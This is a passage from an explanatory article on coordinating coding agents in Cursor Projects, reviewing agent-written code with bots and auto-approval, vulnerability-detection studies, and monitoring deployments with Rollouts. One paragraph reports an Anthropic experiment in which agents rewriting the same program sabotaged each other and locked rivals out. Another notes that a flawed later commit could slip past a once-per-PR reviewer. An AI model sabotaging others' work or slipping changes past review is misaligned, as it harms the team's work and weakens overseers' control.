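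The remedy is also easy to copy. Suppose the shop has to delete customers' saved items everywhere when they close their accounts. This affects the database, the website and the reminder emails, so three agents could each assume another is handling it. The user can ask the coordinator to list every requirement like this before it divides the work. One subagent should then test the assembled feature against the list and be allowed to fix any problems it finds.

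### Several people in one Project

In a shared Project, each person's coordinator has its own worker agents and local context, but a decision made in one chat is available to every agent. The task board shows what everyone's agents are working on and which pull request belongs to each task.

The coordinators can also talk to each other. In one of Khandelwal's examples, an engineer is adding customer reviews to a product page while a designer is redesigning the same page. Their coordinators notice the overlap and arrange for the reviews to go straight into the new design. In another, one person's feature reads from a database that a colleague is restructuring, and the agents agree beforehand on whose change goes first. Khandelwal gives no figures for how often coordinators notice overlaps or keep to their agreements.

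Mediratta and colleagues tested pairs of agents that resemble these examples fairly closely, since each agent worked for a different developer. Besides the clashing requests, they used requests that had to share an interface, such as a function that one agent writes and the other calls. The table shows how often Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Shared interface |
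|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, each given the other's request and a way to send messages | 56% | 83% |
| Two at once, with messages and agreed checkpoints (best version) | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Messages alone recovered only part of the loss. Some agents read them too late. Others agreed on a correct design but still failed, because they changed variable names or quotation marks in the same lines or because each left the merging to the other. When requests clashed, giving each agent the exact text of the other's request helped much more. In a shared Project, people can do this by putting their original requests in the shared documents instead of relying on the coordinators to summarise them for each other.

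Taking turns worked nearly as well, which supports Cursor's idea of agreeing on the order of work first. In nine scripted scenarios in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), planning the order beforehand cut merge conflicts from 13 to 0, while warning agents about collisions as they worked only cut them to 12. By the time a warning arrived, the agent had usually made its edit. Taking turns gets slow when many people are waiting for the same file, but that's probably acceptable for a Project with three or four colleagues.

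Coordinators may also have to decide whose work matters most. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams generally did worse. In the setting most like a Project, four users each wanted a pull request merged before a release, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all four. Teams of Opus 5 agents merged pull requests worth 81% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 92% for a single Opus 5 agent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% for teams and 93% for a single agent.

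The teams mostly failed to put the valuable work first. They did much better when the researchers told a lead agent and everyone else the release manager's order of priority, and the lead immediately dropped the last pull request. Both models then reached 97%, although the researchers ran this version only five times per scenario. In the hardest scenario, a lead without such guidance lowered Opus 5 from 65% to 38%. Colleagues in a Project should therefore rank the tasks on the board themselves and decide which one to drop if time runs out.

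These teams had a harder job than Cursor's coordinators in some ways. They communicated through comments on pull requests, with no shared context or task board, and each user wanted something different. People in a Project usually share a goal and can talk to each other. Results from another of the four settings, a clinic with a full calendar, suggest that shared records could help. Agents there could all read the same patient notes. For four of the five models, teams with only the notes and calendar did at least as well as teams that could also send messages.

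If two people want incompatible things, their agents shouldn't settle the conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model it tested, the agents began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, but agents running older models often locked their rivals out or never settled the conflict.

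Cursor's best example of a shared Project avoids most of these problems because one person takes over from another. When an engineer at Cursor took over an on-call rotation, their coordinator checked in first and then continued from where the previous person had stopped. It already had the work in progress, the issues nobody had dealt with, the incidents and notes to hand over, and the Slack channels and task boards to watch. The new engineer's agent could also take over unfinished tasks directly. A handover like this depends on how complete the notes are, so the person going off duty should still read through the list, since they may know about a problem that nobody has written down.

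### Coordination faults that users report

Agents also get stuck because of ordinary software faults. Users reported several kinds on Cursor's forum (2026) between August and November. These are individual reports, mostly about subagents in general or the /multitask command, so we can't infer from them how common the faults are or whether Projects have them too.

A subagent can hang while its status still reads "Working". Users have also reported finished agents that still appear busy, so the label isn't reliable. The agent's log and branch are better indicators. If neither has changed for half an hour and no long test is running, the agent is probably stuck. One user noticed that the transcript file lagged behind the screen, so it's worth checking both before stopping an agent.

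Other agents sometimes stall because the user doesn't see that they need approval. One user couldn't see a subagent's approval request from the main window. Another reported on Cursor's forum that the request disappeared and that the list of agents didn't show that one of them needed attention. The user can first open the subagent's own chat to look for the request. If it has disappeared there too, they may have to stop the agent and start the task again.

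The third kind of fault occurs after the subagents finish or stop. In one report, the subagents finished but the main agent sat idle for hours, and in another, subagents stopped partway through and the main agent never received any result. Users can spot this when the branches are complete or have stopped changing, but the main agent hasn't reacted. Asking it to check every branch may get it going again. For work that runs overnight, an hourly timer can prompt the main agent to list each subagent, its latest change and what it is waiting for.

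## Reviewing the agents' code and finding security flaws

Someone has to decide whether the agents' finished work is good enough to merge. Cursor expected its design-system Project to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 3 hours 20 minutes to 16 hours 40 minutes a day.

A team can review agents' code in four basic ways, and most will end up mixing them. It can read everything, but then the agents wait for the reader or the reader starts to skim. It can sort changes by risk and read only the dangerous ones closely, which works only as well as the sorting does. It can have bots review first, which gives people a list of suspected problems to start from, but some will be false alarms, and people may be tempted to trust a bot that found nothing. Or it can let an agent approve low-risk changes automatically, in which case customers may use code that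 nobody on the team has seen.

Plenty of agent-written code is already merged without human review. Amplifying, which publishes statistics on coding agents, examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories it classes as significant and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them.

### Approving changes without a human reader

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Vercel, a web hosting company, automates some code approvals. Vercel's engineers had been approving over half of the pull requests in one large repository without writing a comment. The company now has a language model label each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high risk and need a human reviewer. An agent approves low-risk changes, which are styling, documentation,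 tests, refactors (changes to how code is organised that shouldn't affect what it does) and features that are still switched off.

During the trial, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review, and Vercel later reverted none of them. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. The difference is small enough to be chance, and engineers could still ask for a review, so the two groups may have differed. A bigger limitation is that teams only revert a change when they notice a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The model labelled 92% of security-related pull requests as high risk, so about one in twelve could have skipped review.

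The best argument for Vercel's system may be its effect on the changes that people still review. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Human review does not guarantee a safe deployment, though. The one faulty deployment that caused an incident during the trial contained a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

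*PR Routing & Approval* describes a similar agent from Cursor that can approve changes up to a risk level the team chooses. Teams can store approval rules in files next to the code. If a pull request edits those rules, the reviewing agent judges it by the old version, so a coding agent can't loosen a rule and benefit from it in the same change.

The approval agent can also wait for Bugbot and Security Reviewer. It withholds approval if either bot reports something that needs human review or is still running after about eight minutes. But if a bot skipped the latest commit or never started on it, the approval agent decides without that bot's findings. Some teams set Bugbot to run only once per pull request, perhaps to save money. An agent could then push a flawed second commit that Bugbot never checks, and the approval agent could still approve it. Teams that use automatic approval should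 have both bots run on every push.

It also makes sense to let the agent approve only a few kinds of changes at first, such as documentation and styling. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting its classifier's instructions before engineers saw its labels.

### Bugbot

Bugbot, Cursor's general reviewer, reads the diff and any existing comments, then adds its own with an explanation and a suggested fix. On later pushes, it reads only what has changed since its last review, unless the team asks for the full diff each time. Teams can give it rules in a file called BUGBOT.md, and it can learn others from how they respond to its comments. An option called Autofix starts a Cloud Agent to repair what Bugbot finds. Cursor reported in February that teams merged just over 35% of those repairs, so the repairs still need checking.

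Bugbot's findings don't block a merge by default. According to Cursor's *Bugbot*, the check returns "neutral" when it finds a problem, and GitHub lets a neutral check pass even if the team requires the check. To make unresolved findings block a merge, a team has to turn on a separate setting, where Cursor offers it.

The latest performance figures come from Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026), in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper*. Besides the gains in the title, they report that Bugbot finds 10% more bugs per review and finishes 90% of runs in under three minutes. They don't say how many of the bugs it found were real.

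Cursor usually measures this by the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers fix before merging. The rate was 52% when Bugbot left beta in July 2025. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports a rate of 78% across 50,310 public pull requests, well ahead of every rival he tested. A language model decided whether each bug had been fixed.

The independent study *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ranks the bots differently. It examined 54,713 bot comments in 341 popular Python repositories and counted how often someone had marked the comment's thread as resolved.

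| Reviewer | Zhao: fixed before merge | Cynthia and colleagues: marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Neither column is a good guide to which bot is more often right. The two measures count different things, since a developer can close a thread without changing any code, or fix the code and forget to close the thread. About 88% of Cursor's resolved comments also concerned code that was missing or did the wrong thing, while a fifth of Copilot's were about documentation, and such comments are usually easier to agree with.

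Unresolved comments aren't necessarily wrong either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. Developers called the comment mistaken in 67 of them and accepted its advice in 114. GitHub (2026) now lets users give a reason when they resolve a comment, which should make numbers like these easier to interpret.

Too many comments can be a problem. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers 4,532 pull requests written by agents, reports that those with more bot comments took longer to settle and that their comments were less relevant on average. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only bots had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The bots probably don't account for the whole gap,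 since people also tend not to review changes they don't want.

### How Security Reviewer works

Bugbot reports some security problems, but Security Reviewer looks only for those. It runs on every pull request and reads the change in the context of the whole codebase. Lalkaka says it tries to determine where user input enters, what it passes through and where it ends up. For example, text that a customer types into the shop's discount box passes through the pricing code into a database query, where it could run as a command unless something along the path prevents it.

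Security Reviewer then posts a comment with a severity, an attack path (the steps an attacker would take) and a fix that the developer can apply with one click. By default, it looks for:

- injection, where user input runs as a command in a database, a terminal, a page template or a staff directory
- missing or broken login and permission checks on new and changed routes, the addresses at which a program accepts requests
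- passwords and other secrets in the source code
- unsafe deserialization, where a program rebuilds objects from outside data in a way that can run an attacker's code, and redirects that can send visitors to an attacker's site
- updates to outside libraries that bring in known vulnerabilities
- insecure default settings in servers and other infrastructure.

Teams can switch individual checks on or off and add their own instructions, according to Cursor's *Security Review*. They must also connect at least one tool, such as a Slack channel for the findings. Developers can use the /review-security command to run the same review before they push code. A separate product, Vulnerability Remediation, covers code already in the main version.

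Lalkaka contrasts this with static analysis, in which a program checks code against fixed rules without running it. Suppose the shop's website checks, for every page under /account, that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. An agent tidying the code moves invoice downloads from /account/invoices to /downloads. The check still works, but it no longer runs for invoices, so any customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the address. No line in the diff looks dangerous, so a rule that searches for dangerous lines finds nothing. A reviewer has to ask who can reach the new page and what restricts access to it. The change is also a refactor, which Vercel's system would normally treat as low risk.

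The contrast slightly understates what static analysis can do. Good tools also trace data through a program. The shop could also write a rule that every page showing an order must run the check, but someone has to think of that rule before the mistake happens.

The two methods can also work together. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) used language models to filter out false warnings from CodeQL, a static analysis tool. The most aggressive setup caught 93% of the false warnings, but 30% of the warnings it dismissed were real. A more careful setup caught 68%, and about 9% of the warnings it dismissed were real. A team that adds such a filter should keep the dismissed warnings and check a few of them.

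### What the acceptance rate leaves out

At launch, Cursor reported that Security Reviewer's average review time had fallen from 4.8 to 3.8 minutes and that the share of its comments developers accepted had risen from 45–50% to 60–70%. Lalkaka's post doesn't explain what the earlier figures refer to, how many reviews they cover, or whether the review time is the bot's or a person's. Security Reviewer had already been in beta, so the comparison could be between two versions of the bot. The shorter review time is useful, but it doesn't show whether the bot finds more flaws.

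The acceptance rate is more informative, since developers tend to ignore a bot that is usually wrong. But they may accept a harmless change because it takes one click, and in a Project another agent may accept it instead. The main limitation is that the rate covers only the comments the bot made, so it excludes the flaws the bot missed.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 pull requests contain a security flaw. A reviewer catches 70% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the 970 clean pull requests.

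| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 21 | 9 |
| No flaw | about 48 | about 922 |

Only about 30% of the alarms are real, even though the reviewer correctly passes about 95% of the clean changes, because clean changes are so much more common than flawed ones. The reviewer is still worth using. Reading the 69 flagged pull requests at ten minutes each takes eleven and a half hours, while reading all 1,000 takes about 167. About 1% of the changes with no alarm have a flaw, compared with 3% of all changes.

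For 60–70% of its alarms to be real, the bot could wrongly flag only about 1 to 1.5% of the clean changes. One way to achieve this is to have it report only high-confidence findings. If that halved both its true and false alarms, it would miss about 20 flaws instead of 9, but a team that looked only at its acceptance rate wouldn't notice because that rate would stay the same.

### Tests on real vulnerabilities

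Counting the flaws a reviewer misses requires code with known flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 265 vulnerabilities from nine large open-source projects, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The researchers traced nearly all of them to the change that introduced the flaw. They then gave eight models that change, its description and the surrounding code, with no hint about what was wrong. A model got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it had explained the actual cause.

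The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 found the most, about three in four each, and the differences among them could be due to chance. This is impressive because any review the projects did before merging these changes had missed the flaws.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) similarly distinguishes between blocking a bad change and knowing what is wrong with it. The distinction matters for one-click fixes and Autofix because an agent with the wrong diagnosis may repair the wrong thing and close the comment, and the team will think it has dealt with the flaw.

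The test probably overstates how well the models would do at an ordinary web company. The projects use C, C++ and Rust, and nearly half of the flaws were memory-handling errors, which most languages for building websites prevent. On average, the models found 73% of the memory flaws but only 52% of the logic errors, which include the invoice mistake. The models also did worse on flaws that involved many files, finding 70% of those with their cause in one file and 39% of those spread over five or more.

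Airbnb's code is closer to the shop's. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested agents on 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability Airbnb later confirmed and fixed. The agents were given the prompt that Airbnb uses in its real reviews. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the flaws, Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%. Because there were only 40 cases and one run each, the true figure for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 38% to 67%. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-6 Sol found 20 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol in the test by Yang and colleagues.

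The reasons the models missed flaws may be more useful than their scores. Opus returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files, mostly because the diff was small and looked harmless. Permission flaws often get in through such diffs, for example a one-line change to a parameter or setting. In another case, Sonnet found code that bypassed a permission check but described it as unconventional style. GPT-5.5 found that a stranger could use the same code to act on behalf of any user.

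Airbnb's prompt also told the agents that it was better to miss a theoretical problem than to create noise. For most of the flaws they missed, they reported nothing. When the researchers gave the agents a different prompt and had them search the code for existing flaws, Sonnet's score rose to 71%. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole increase to the prompt, but the original instructions probably caused some of the agents' failures to report anything. Teams face the same choice between missing problems and creating noise when they write custom instructions for Security Reviewer.

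Neither study measured false alarms, but Yang and colleagues also gave the models a version of each change with the known flaw repaired. Depending on the model, 60% to 97% of the repaired changes still drew at least one finding. Some of these findings may be real, since the code is complicated and could contain other flaws. Even so, the 5% in the example above looks optimistic for a bot that reports everything plausible. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) also found that a large share of language models' warnings on real projects were false, though older tools often produced far more warnings, most of them also false.

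Tools made for security don't always find more flaws than general coding agents. With the same model, OpenAI's Codex Security plugin found 8.3 points fewer flaws than a general coding agent, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software found 7.7 points more, but wrote more reports and cost about ten times as much. Cursor's launch post doesn't include such a test, so we don't know which of these two tools Security Reviewer resembles.

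A team can roughly estimate how many flaws the bot catches by copying Airbnb's method. The team picks twenty flaws it has already fixed, recreates the change that introduced each one on a separate branch, and runs /review-security on it. If the bot finds 14, its true detection rate for such flaws is probably between 48% and 85%. That range is wide, but it is based on the team's own code, and the six misses show what people still need to look for. The bot shouldn't see the later fix or the original bug report, because either would make the test too easy.

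### Whether the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

A model that doesn't know a code pattern is dangerous may write it and then approve it in review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human reviewers, but concedes this risk when the writing and reviewing agents use models from the same family. It recommends reviewers based on different models.

Cursor's customers can easily end up with the same model writing and reviewing their code. Bugbot now runs on Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, which many of them also use to write code. If a company blocks Composer 2.5, Bugbot switches to the next best model available. This is a crude way to separate author and reviewer, because the block also stops people from writing code with Composer. It is simpler to have another company's model write the most sensitive code.

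There is some evidence that different models miss the same flaws. All eight models in the study by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 flaws, when the expected number would have been less than one if their mistakes were unrelated. Those flaws might be very hard to find, or the judge might have been too strict about them. If the blind spots are real, they extend across models from five companies, and a reviewer from another company won't remove them. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, agents reviewed code written by other copies of the same model, but this didn't reliably fix the problems.

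But other results suggest that a second model is worth having. Grok 4.6 alone found 78% of the flaws, while Grok, GPT-6 Sol and GLM together found 90%. Adding the other five models barely helped. At Airbnb, GPT-5.5 three times read a file that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably spotted the pattern. However, combining reviewers also increases the number of false alarms.

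Some of a model's apparent blind spots come from a lack of context. *Antaeus* (2026) tested a system that selects and organises the relevant parts of a repository before a model looks for logic flaws. With Opus 4.7 it found 20 of 35 flaws, compared with 13 for the best alternative, and the newer Opus 4.8 also found 20. It produced more false alarms than ordinary agents did. If the result holds elsewhere, a reviewer with better context could still catch many of a coding agent's mistakes, even if both use the same model.

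None of these studies directly tests the objection. That would require several models to write code, then each to review its own work and the others'. The two studies of pull requests used flaws from the history of real projects, and the researchers didn't match reviewers with code those reviewers had written.

For now, people are most useful for catching the flaws that all three models at Airbnb consistently missed. These included mistakes in business rules, requests that could exhaust a server, and responses that exposed fields meant only for staff. In the shop, an agent might let customers apply the same discount code twice, or include the supplier's price in the data behind a product page. These mistakes can't be recognized from the code alone, so someone who knows the business has to write the rules down for the bots or check for violations themselves. The models also missed outside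 libraries with known vulnerabilities, because they had no tool to look them up. Security Reviewer is supposed to cover those, but an ordinary dependency scanner is an easy second check.

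## Watching a change after it is deployed

Reviewers who see only a diff can easily miss some faults. A database query, for example, might take a few milliseconds on the 200 orders in a test database and several seconds on the four million in the real one. Somebody therefore has to check how each change behaves once customers are using it. Cursor wants agents to do that too, and it bought Firetiger, which already made agents for this purpose.

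### Firetiger before and after the sale

Rustam Lalkaka and Achille Roussel founded Firetiger in 2024, according to Prades. They had helped build and run large systems at Cloudflare, Twitch, Segment and Twilio, and they wanted agents to take over the repetitive work of keeping such systems healthy. (One of Firetiger's investors, Sequoia Capital, puts the founding in 2025, the year it invested.)

Firetiger's agents monitored deployments for regressions. They also investigated outages and other urgent faults, and passed their findings to coding agents. Sequoia says the agents combined telemetry with an understanding of the customer's code and business. For example, telemetry might show that checkout slowed down at 14:05, and the code might show that only one of that afternoon's changes touched checkout. An agent that knows the business can also tell that a slow checkout is more urgent than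 a slow report that accountants open once a month.

Firetiger left the repairs to coding agents, so a maker of coding agents was a natural buyer. Prades didn't disclose the terms or say whether existing customers could keep using Firetiger's product. This matters most to those who paired the product with another company's coding agent, because Cursor sells Rollouts only to customers on its Teams and Enterprise plans.

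Cursor rebuilt Firetiger's Change Monitors as Rollouts, so a team that liked Firetiger's version should test the new one before relying on it.

Rollouts also does less than Firetiger's agents did. It starts work when a team deploys a change, so an expired security certificate or a payment provider outage would not trigger it. Cursor mentions incident investigation as a job for agents that customers build with the Agent SDK, and Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), which covers releases up to 6 November, lists no ready-made bot for it. A team that adopts Rollouts still needs its ordinary alerts and someone on call.

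### From the diff to a monitoring plan

An administrator has to turn on Rollouts in Cursor's dashboard and connect it to source control, the team's deployment system and a telemetry provider such as Datadog, Grafana or Honeycomb. Rollouts then starts with the next pull request. It supports Origin and GitHub for source control. Teams on GitLab or Bitbucket would have to build something similar with the Agent SDK, which supports both services.

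Rollouts bases its monitoring plan on the diff and the systems it affects. For the shop's discount box, the plan might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Risks | Looking up a code slows down checkout; a fault in the lookup blocks orders that have no code |
| Intended effect | The average order value falls slightly |
| Signals to check | Checkout's response time and error rate in each region; completed orders per hour; share of codes rejected |
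| Gaps in instrumentation | Nothing records why the shop rejected a code |

Stating the intended effect keeps Rollouts from reporting the discount itself as a fault. Lalkaka says Rollouts can tell a deliberate spike from a regression, but its only evidence of what is deliberate is the code, the pull request and whatever else it reads. If an agent wrote all of these, it may have described a side effect as intended. Giving the expected effect a limit is safer. "Average order value falls by up to 3%" would let Rollouts catch a bug that applies every discount twice, while "average order value falls" might not.

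Users can correct the plan by editing it in the pull request, and Rollouts then uses their version. It is worth spending a minute or two on this for any change to payments or logins. The most useful additions are usually facts about the business, such as that half the day's orders arrive between 18:00 and 21:00, or that a partner company downloads the price list every night.

After the deploy, Rollouts posts its verdicts on the pull request. "Verified healthy" only means that the signals in the plan looked normal, so Rollouts can miss problems that those signals don't show.

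### Why an ordinary alert can miss a regression

Most teams already have alerts that fire when the share of all requests that fail passes a threshold, such as 1%. Lalkaka says Rollouts can catch a regression in one endpoint (an address at which a program accepts one kind of request) in one region before such an alert does. This is plausible because that endpoint may handle too few of the requests for its failures to push the overall rate past the threshold.

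Suppose the shop's servers handle a million requests an hour, and 2% of these go to the checkout endpoint in one region. Normally 0.5% of requests fail everywhere. After a deploy, 3% of requests to that endpoint fail, and nothing else changes. The global error rate is now:

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 3% = 0.55%

Failures at the endpoint have risen from 100 to 600 an hour, but the global error rate has barely moved and the alert hasn't fired. The endpoint's own error rate would have to pass 25.5% before the alert fired. Lowering the global threshold to 0.55% wouldn't help much, since the global rate probably drifts by more than 0.05 percentage points on a normal day.

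Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* describes the same problem in Jira, a widely used program for tracking work. A regression may affect just one endpoint, for administrators at three customers, long before it shows in global figures. Atlassian built a system that monitors each endpoint separately for each customer and connected it to a coding agent that looks for the cause of a regression. Atlassian says the system helped it detect and mitigate more than eight regressions in a few months. It sells that coding agent, so it has an interest in the result, but its account is at least some evidence from outside Cursor that monitoring small portions of traffic is worthwhile.

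### Why Rollouts checks only a few signals

Checking every small slice for hidden regressions would produce too many false alarms. With 50 endpoints, six regions and five measurements for each combination, the shop would have 1,500 signals to check. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless deploy would trigger 15 on average. Ten such deploys a day would produce 150 false alarms, and people would soon stop reading them.

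A plan with 12 signals averages 0.12 false alarms per deploy, or about one every eight deploys. The shop could match that rate while checking all 1,500 signals, but only by making each check strict enough to raise a false alarm once in 12,500 deploys. If the random variation follows a normal curve, a regression would then have to push its signal about 60% further from the baseline to trigger an alarm. The shorter plan can therefore catch smaller regressions without raising more false alarms, as long as they show up in one of its 12 signals.

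Rollouts can't detect problems outside the monitoring plan. Suppose the discount box at checkout keeps each database connection open slightly longer than before. The shop's search page uses the same database and starts to run out of connections. A model that reads the diff will include checkout in the plan but may leave out search. Rollouts could then verify the change as healthy while search fails for thousands of customers.

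The global alerts are a good backup here, because a fault in a shared system tends to affect much of the traffic. Adding a few broad signals to every plan, such as the overall error rate and the number of completed orders, also helps. Fifteen signals would still produce only 0.15 false alarms per deploy.

Actual false-alarm rates may be higher, since these figures assume Rollouts checks each signal once. If it checks every five minutes for an hour, each signal has twelve chances to trigger a false alarm. Lalkaka doesn't explain in the post how often Rollouts checks or how it decides that a difference is large enough to report.

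### How much traffic a verdict needs

A handful of requests is too few to judge an error rate during a rollout. If a bad change makes 3% of requests fail on average, and an endpoint gets 40 requests in an hour, there is about a 30% chance that none of them fail.

Suppose the team wants a 90% chance of catching a regression and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the normal error rate is reliably 0.5%, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 300 requests, and detecting a rise to 0.7% takes about 18,000. The table shows how long the shop would have to wait for that many requests.

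| Where the new version runs | Requests per hour | Rise to 3% | Rise to 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole endpoint | 20,000 | 1 minute | 55 minutes |
| A progressive rollout to 5% of traffic | 1,000 | 18 minutes | 18 hours |
| Staging | 40 | 7.5 hours | 19 days |

So a progressive rollout that spends ten minutes at 5% will probably move on before anyone could detect even the larger regression. This endpoint is small, and the team could go faster if it cared only about the shop as a whole, but for a change to checkout it makes sense to stay at 5% for at least twenty minutes.

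Staging is still good for finding outright failures, such as a page that fails every time. But a healthy result there is only weak evidence against a fault that affects one customer in fifty, unless the team sends artificial traffic through staging.

An inconclusive verdict is often correct for an endpoint with little traffic. But people may start to read it as "probably fine", particularly if they get several a day. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance what to do next, such as having the change's author test the feature by hand or check the figures again after the weekend.

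### What counts as normal

A baseline from before the deploy works well if nothing else has changed since, which is rarely the case in an online shop. Suppose checkout takes 200 milliseconds at 07:00 and 260 at 09:00 because more people are shopping. A deploy at 08:00 will seem to have slowed it by 30%. The opposite mistake is just as easy in the evening, when falling traffic can hide a real slowdown.

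Comparing with the same hour a week earlier removes most of this effect, though it fails on the first day of a sale. A progressive rollout allows a better comparison, between servers running the old version and servers running the new one at the same time. Outside conditions such as the weather, an advertising campaign or a slow payment provider then affect both groups. Lalkaka's post doesn't say which of these comparisons Rollouts makes. The team can write its preference into the plan, then check in the first few reports whether Rollouts followed it.

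Some signals have no baseline. Lalkaka calls missing instrumentation the most common reason that a bad change goes unnoticed, though he gives no figures, and Rollouts points out such gaps before the merge. If the missing measurement is added in the same pull request as the change, there are no earlier readings to compare with. In the example plan, the shop should therefore first merge a small change that records why its existing gift-card form rejects codes, let it run for a week, and then release the discount box. An entirely new feature has no earlier behaviour to measure, so it needs a fixed limit instead, such as "at most 1% of lookups fail".

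Some faults appear long after a change is deployed. A program that gradually uses up memory may run normally for three days, and a mistake in the monthly invoices won't appear until the end of the month. Cursor doesn't specify how long Rollouts keeps watching, so whoever makes a change that could cause a slow fault should set a date to check for it, in the plan or in their own calendar.

### Finding the change responsible

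In the announcement, Lalkaka mentions the chore of working out which of eleven changes broke checkout. If the changes went live an hour apart, the timing alone may be enough for Rollouts to identify the cause. If they all went live in one deploy, the before-and-after comparison is the same for all eleven, so Rollouts has to infer from the diffs which change could have broken checkout.

That should work when only one of the changes touches the failing code. It is harder when the cause is indirect, as with the database connections above, because the change responsible has no obvious link to search. A wrong guess also wastes time, because the team reverts a harmless change, waits for the deploy, and finds that nothing has improved.

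If nobody can identify a likely cause, the team can remove half the changes, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat with whichever half contains it. With eleven changes this takes up to four rounds, so at twenty minutes a round, checkout could stay broken for an hour and twenty minutes. Most teams would rather go back to the previous release and investigate afterwards.

Smaller deploys prevent much of the trouble. They will probably matter more as agents write more of the code, because a team that used to merge eleven changes a day may soon merge fifty. At the least, the team can deploy risky changes separately and group documentation and styling changes together.

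Two agents may also start repairing the same fault. A Project that follows the bug-report channel could send a subagent to fix checkout while Rollouts passes its finding to a Cloud Agent. The team should assign the repair to one agent and tell the other to add its evidence to the existing pull request.

### Choosing a response

Rollouts can send a message, prepare a revert or ask a Cloud Agent for a fix. Lalkaka says it can also pause a progressive rollout, but Cursor's changelog doesn't mention this. Pausing may depend on the team's deployment system, so it's worth testing on a harmless change before relying on it.

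Pausing the rollout is the most valuable of these responses when nobody is available. Suppose the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour and a change makes 5% of them fail. If the change is live for everyone and it takes an hour to approve and deploy the revert, the shop loses about 300 orders. Pausing the rollout at 10% of traffic would reduce that to about 30. A pause is also easy to undo if the alarm was false.

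Asking a Cloud Agent for a fix is riskier when customers are already affected. The agent may misdiagnose the problem, and its fix needs its own review, tests and deploy. Reverting first is usually better, because the agent can then work on a corrected version without time pressure.

Some rival tools act without waiting for a person. CircleCI's *Smart deployments continuous release validation with automatic rollback* describes a system that listens for alerts during a set period after each deploy. If an alert meets the team's criteria, the system starts rolling back to the last successful release. If no such alert arrives during the period, it counts the release as a success.

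CircleCI's system can end an outage while everyone is asleep, but it depends on the team's existing alerts. In the example with the 2% endpoint, a global alert would never fire, and the system would record a success. Rollouts might detect the problem but would need someone to approve the revert.

A rollback removes everything in the release, including the ten changes that did no harm, but it is fast because the old version already exists. A revert removes only the suspect change, but the team has to build, test and deploy the result like any other new version. A company could reasonably use both, with an automatic rollback for severe failures and Rollouts for smaller ones.

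### When a revert makes things worse

A revert restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code has already done. The most common example is a database migration, which changes how a program's data is structured. Suppose the shop moves gift messages into a new table and deletes the old column. If an agent later reverts the code, the old version will try to read a column that no longer exists. Checkout, which was only slow before the revert, may then fail completely.

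Even if the column is still there, customers may have written new messages that exist only in the new table. The old code doesn't read that table, so those gifts would arrive without a message. Other changes also have effects that restoring the old code won't undo. The shop can't unsend an email, and it will have to refund customers whose cards it charged twice.

The standard precaution is to divide the migration into steps that the team can reverse one at a time:

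1. Add the new table and leave the old column in place.
2. Write each new message to both places, and copy the old messages across.
3. Read messages from the new table while still writing to both.
4. Stop writing to the old column after a few weeks without problems, and delete it later.

A problem in the third step is then easy to undo because the old column is still complete, and only the deletion is final. This takes several pull requests instead of one, which adds little work when agents write them. A Project's coordinator can follow the same steps if the user asks for them at the start.

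If the team can't reverse a change, someone should note that in the monitoring plan and name the person to call. Otherwise, during an incident, whoever is on call may approve a neat revert prepared by Rollouts without reading the diff carefully.

### Feature flags and other missing parts

When Cursor released Rollouts in September, it said support was coming soon for feature flags, which turn part of a program on or off for chosen users without another deploy. With flags, Rollouts could directly send more or less traffic to a feature. Lalkaka also promised that Rollouts would take into account deploy freezes, when a team stops releasing changes, and release trains, which are scheduled releases that include whatever is ready. Releasebot lists no release up to 6 November that adds any of these.

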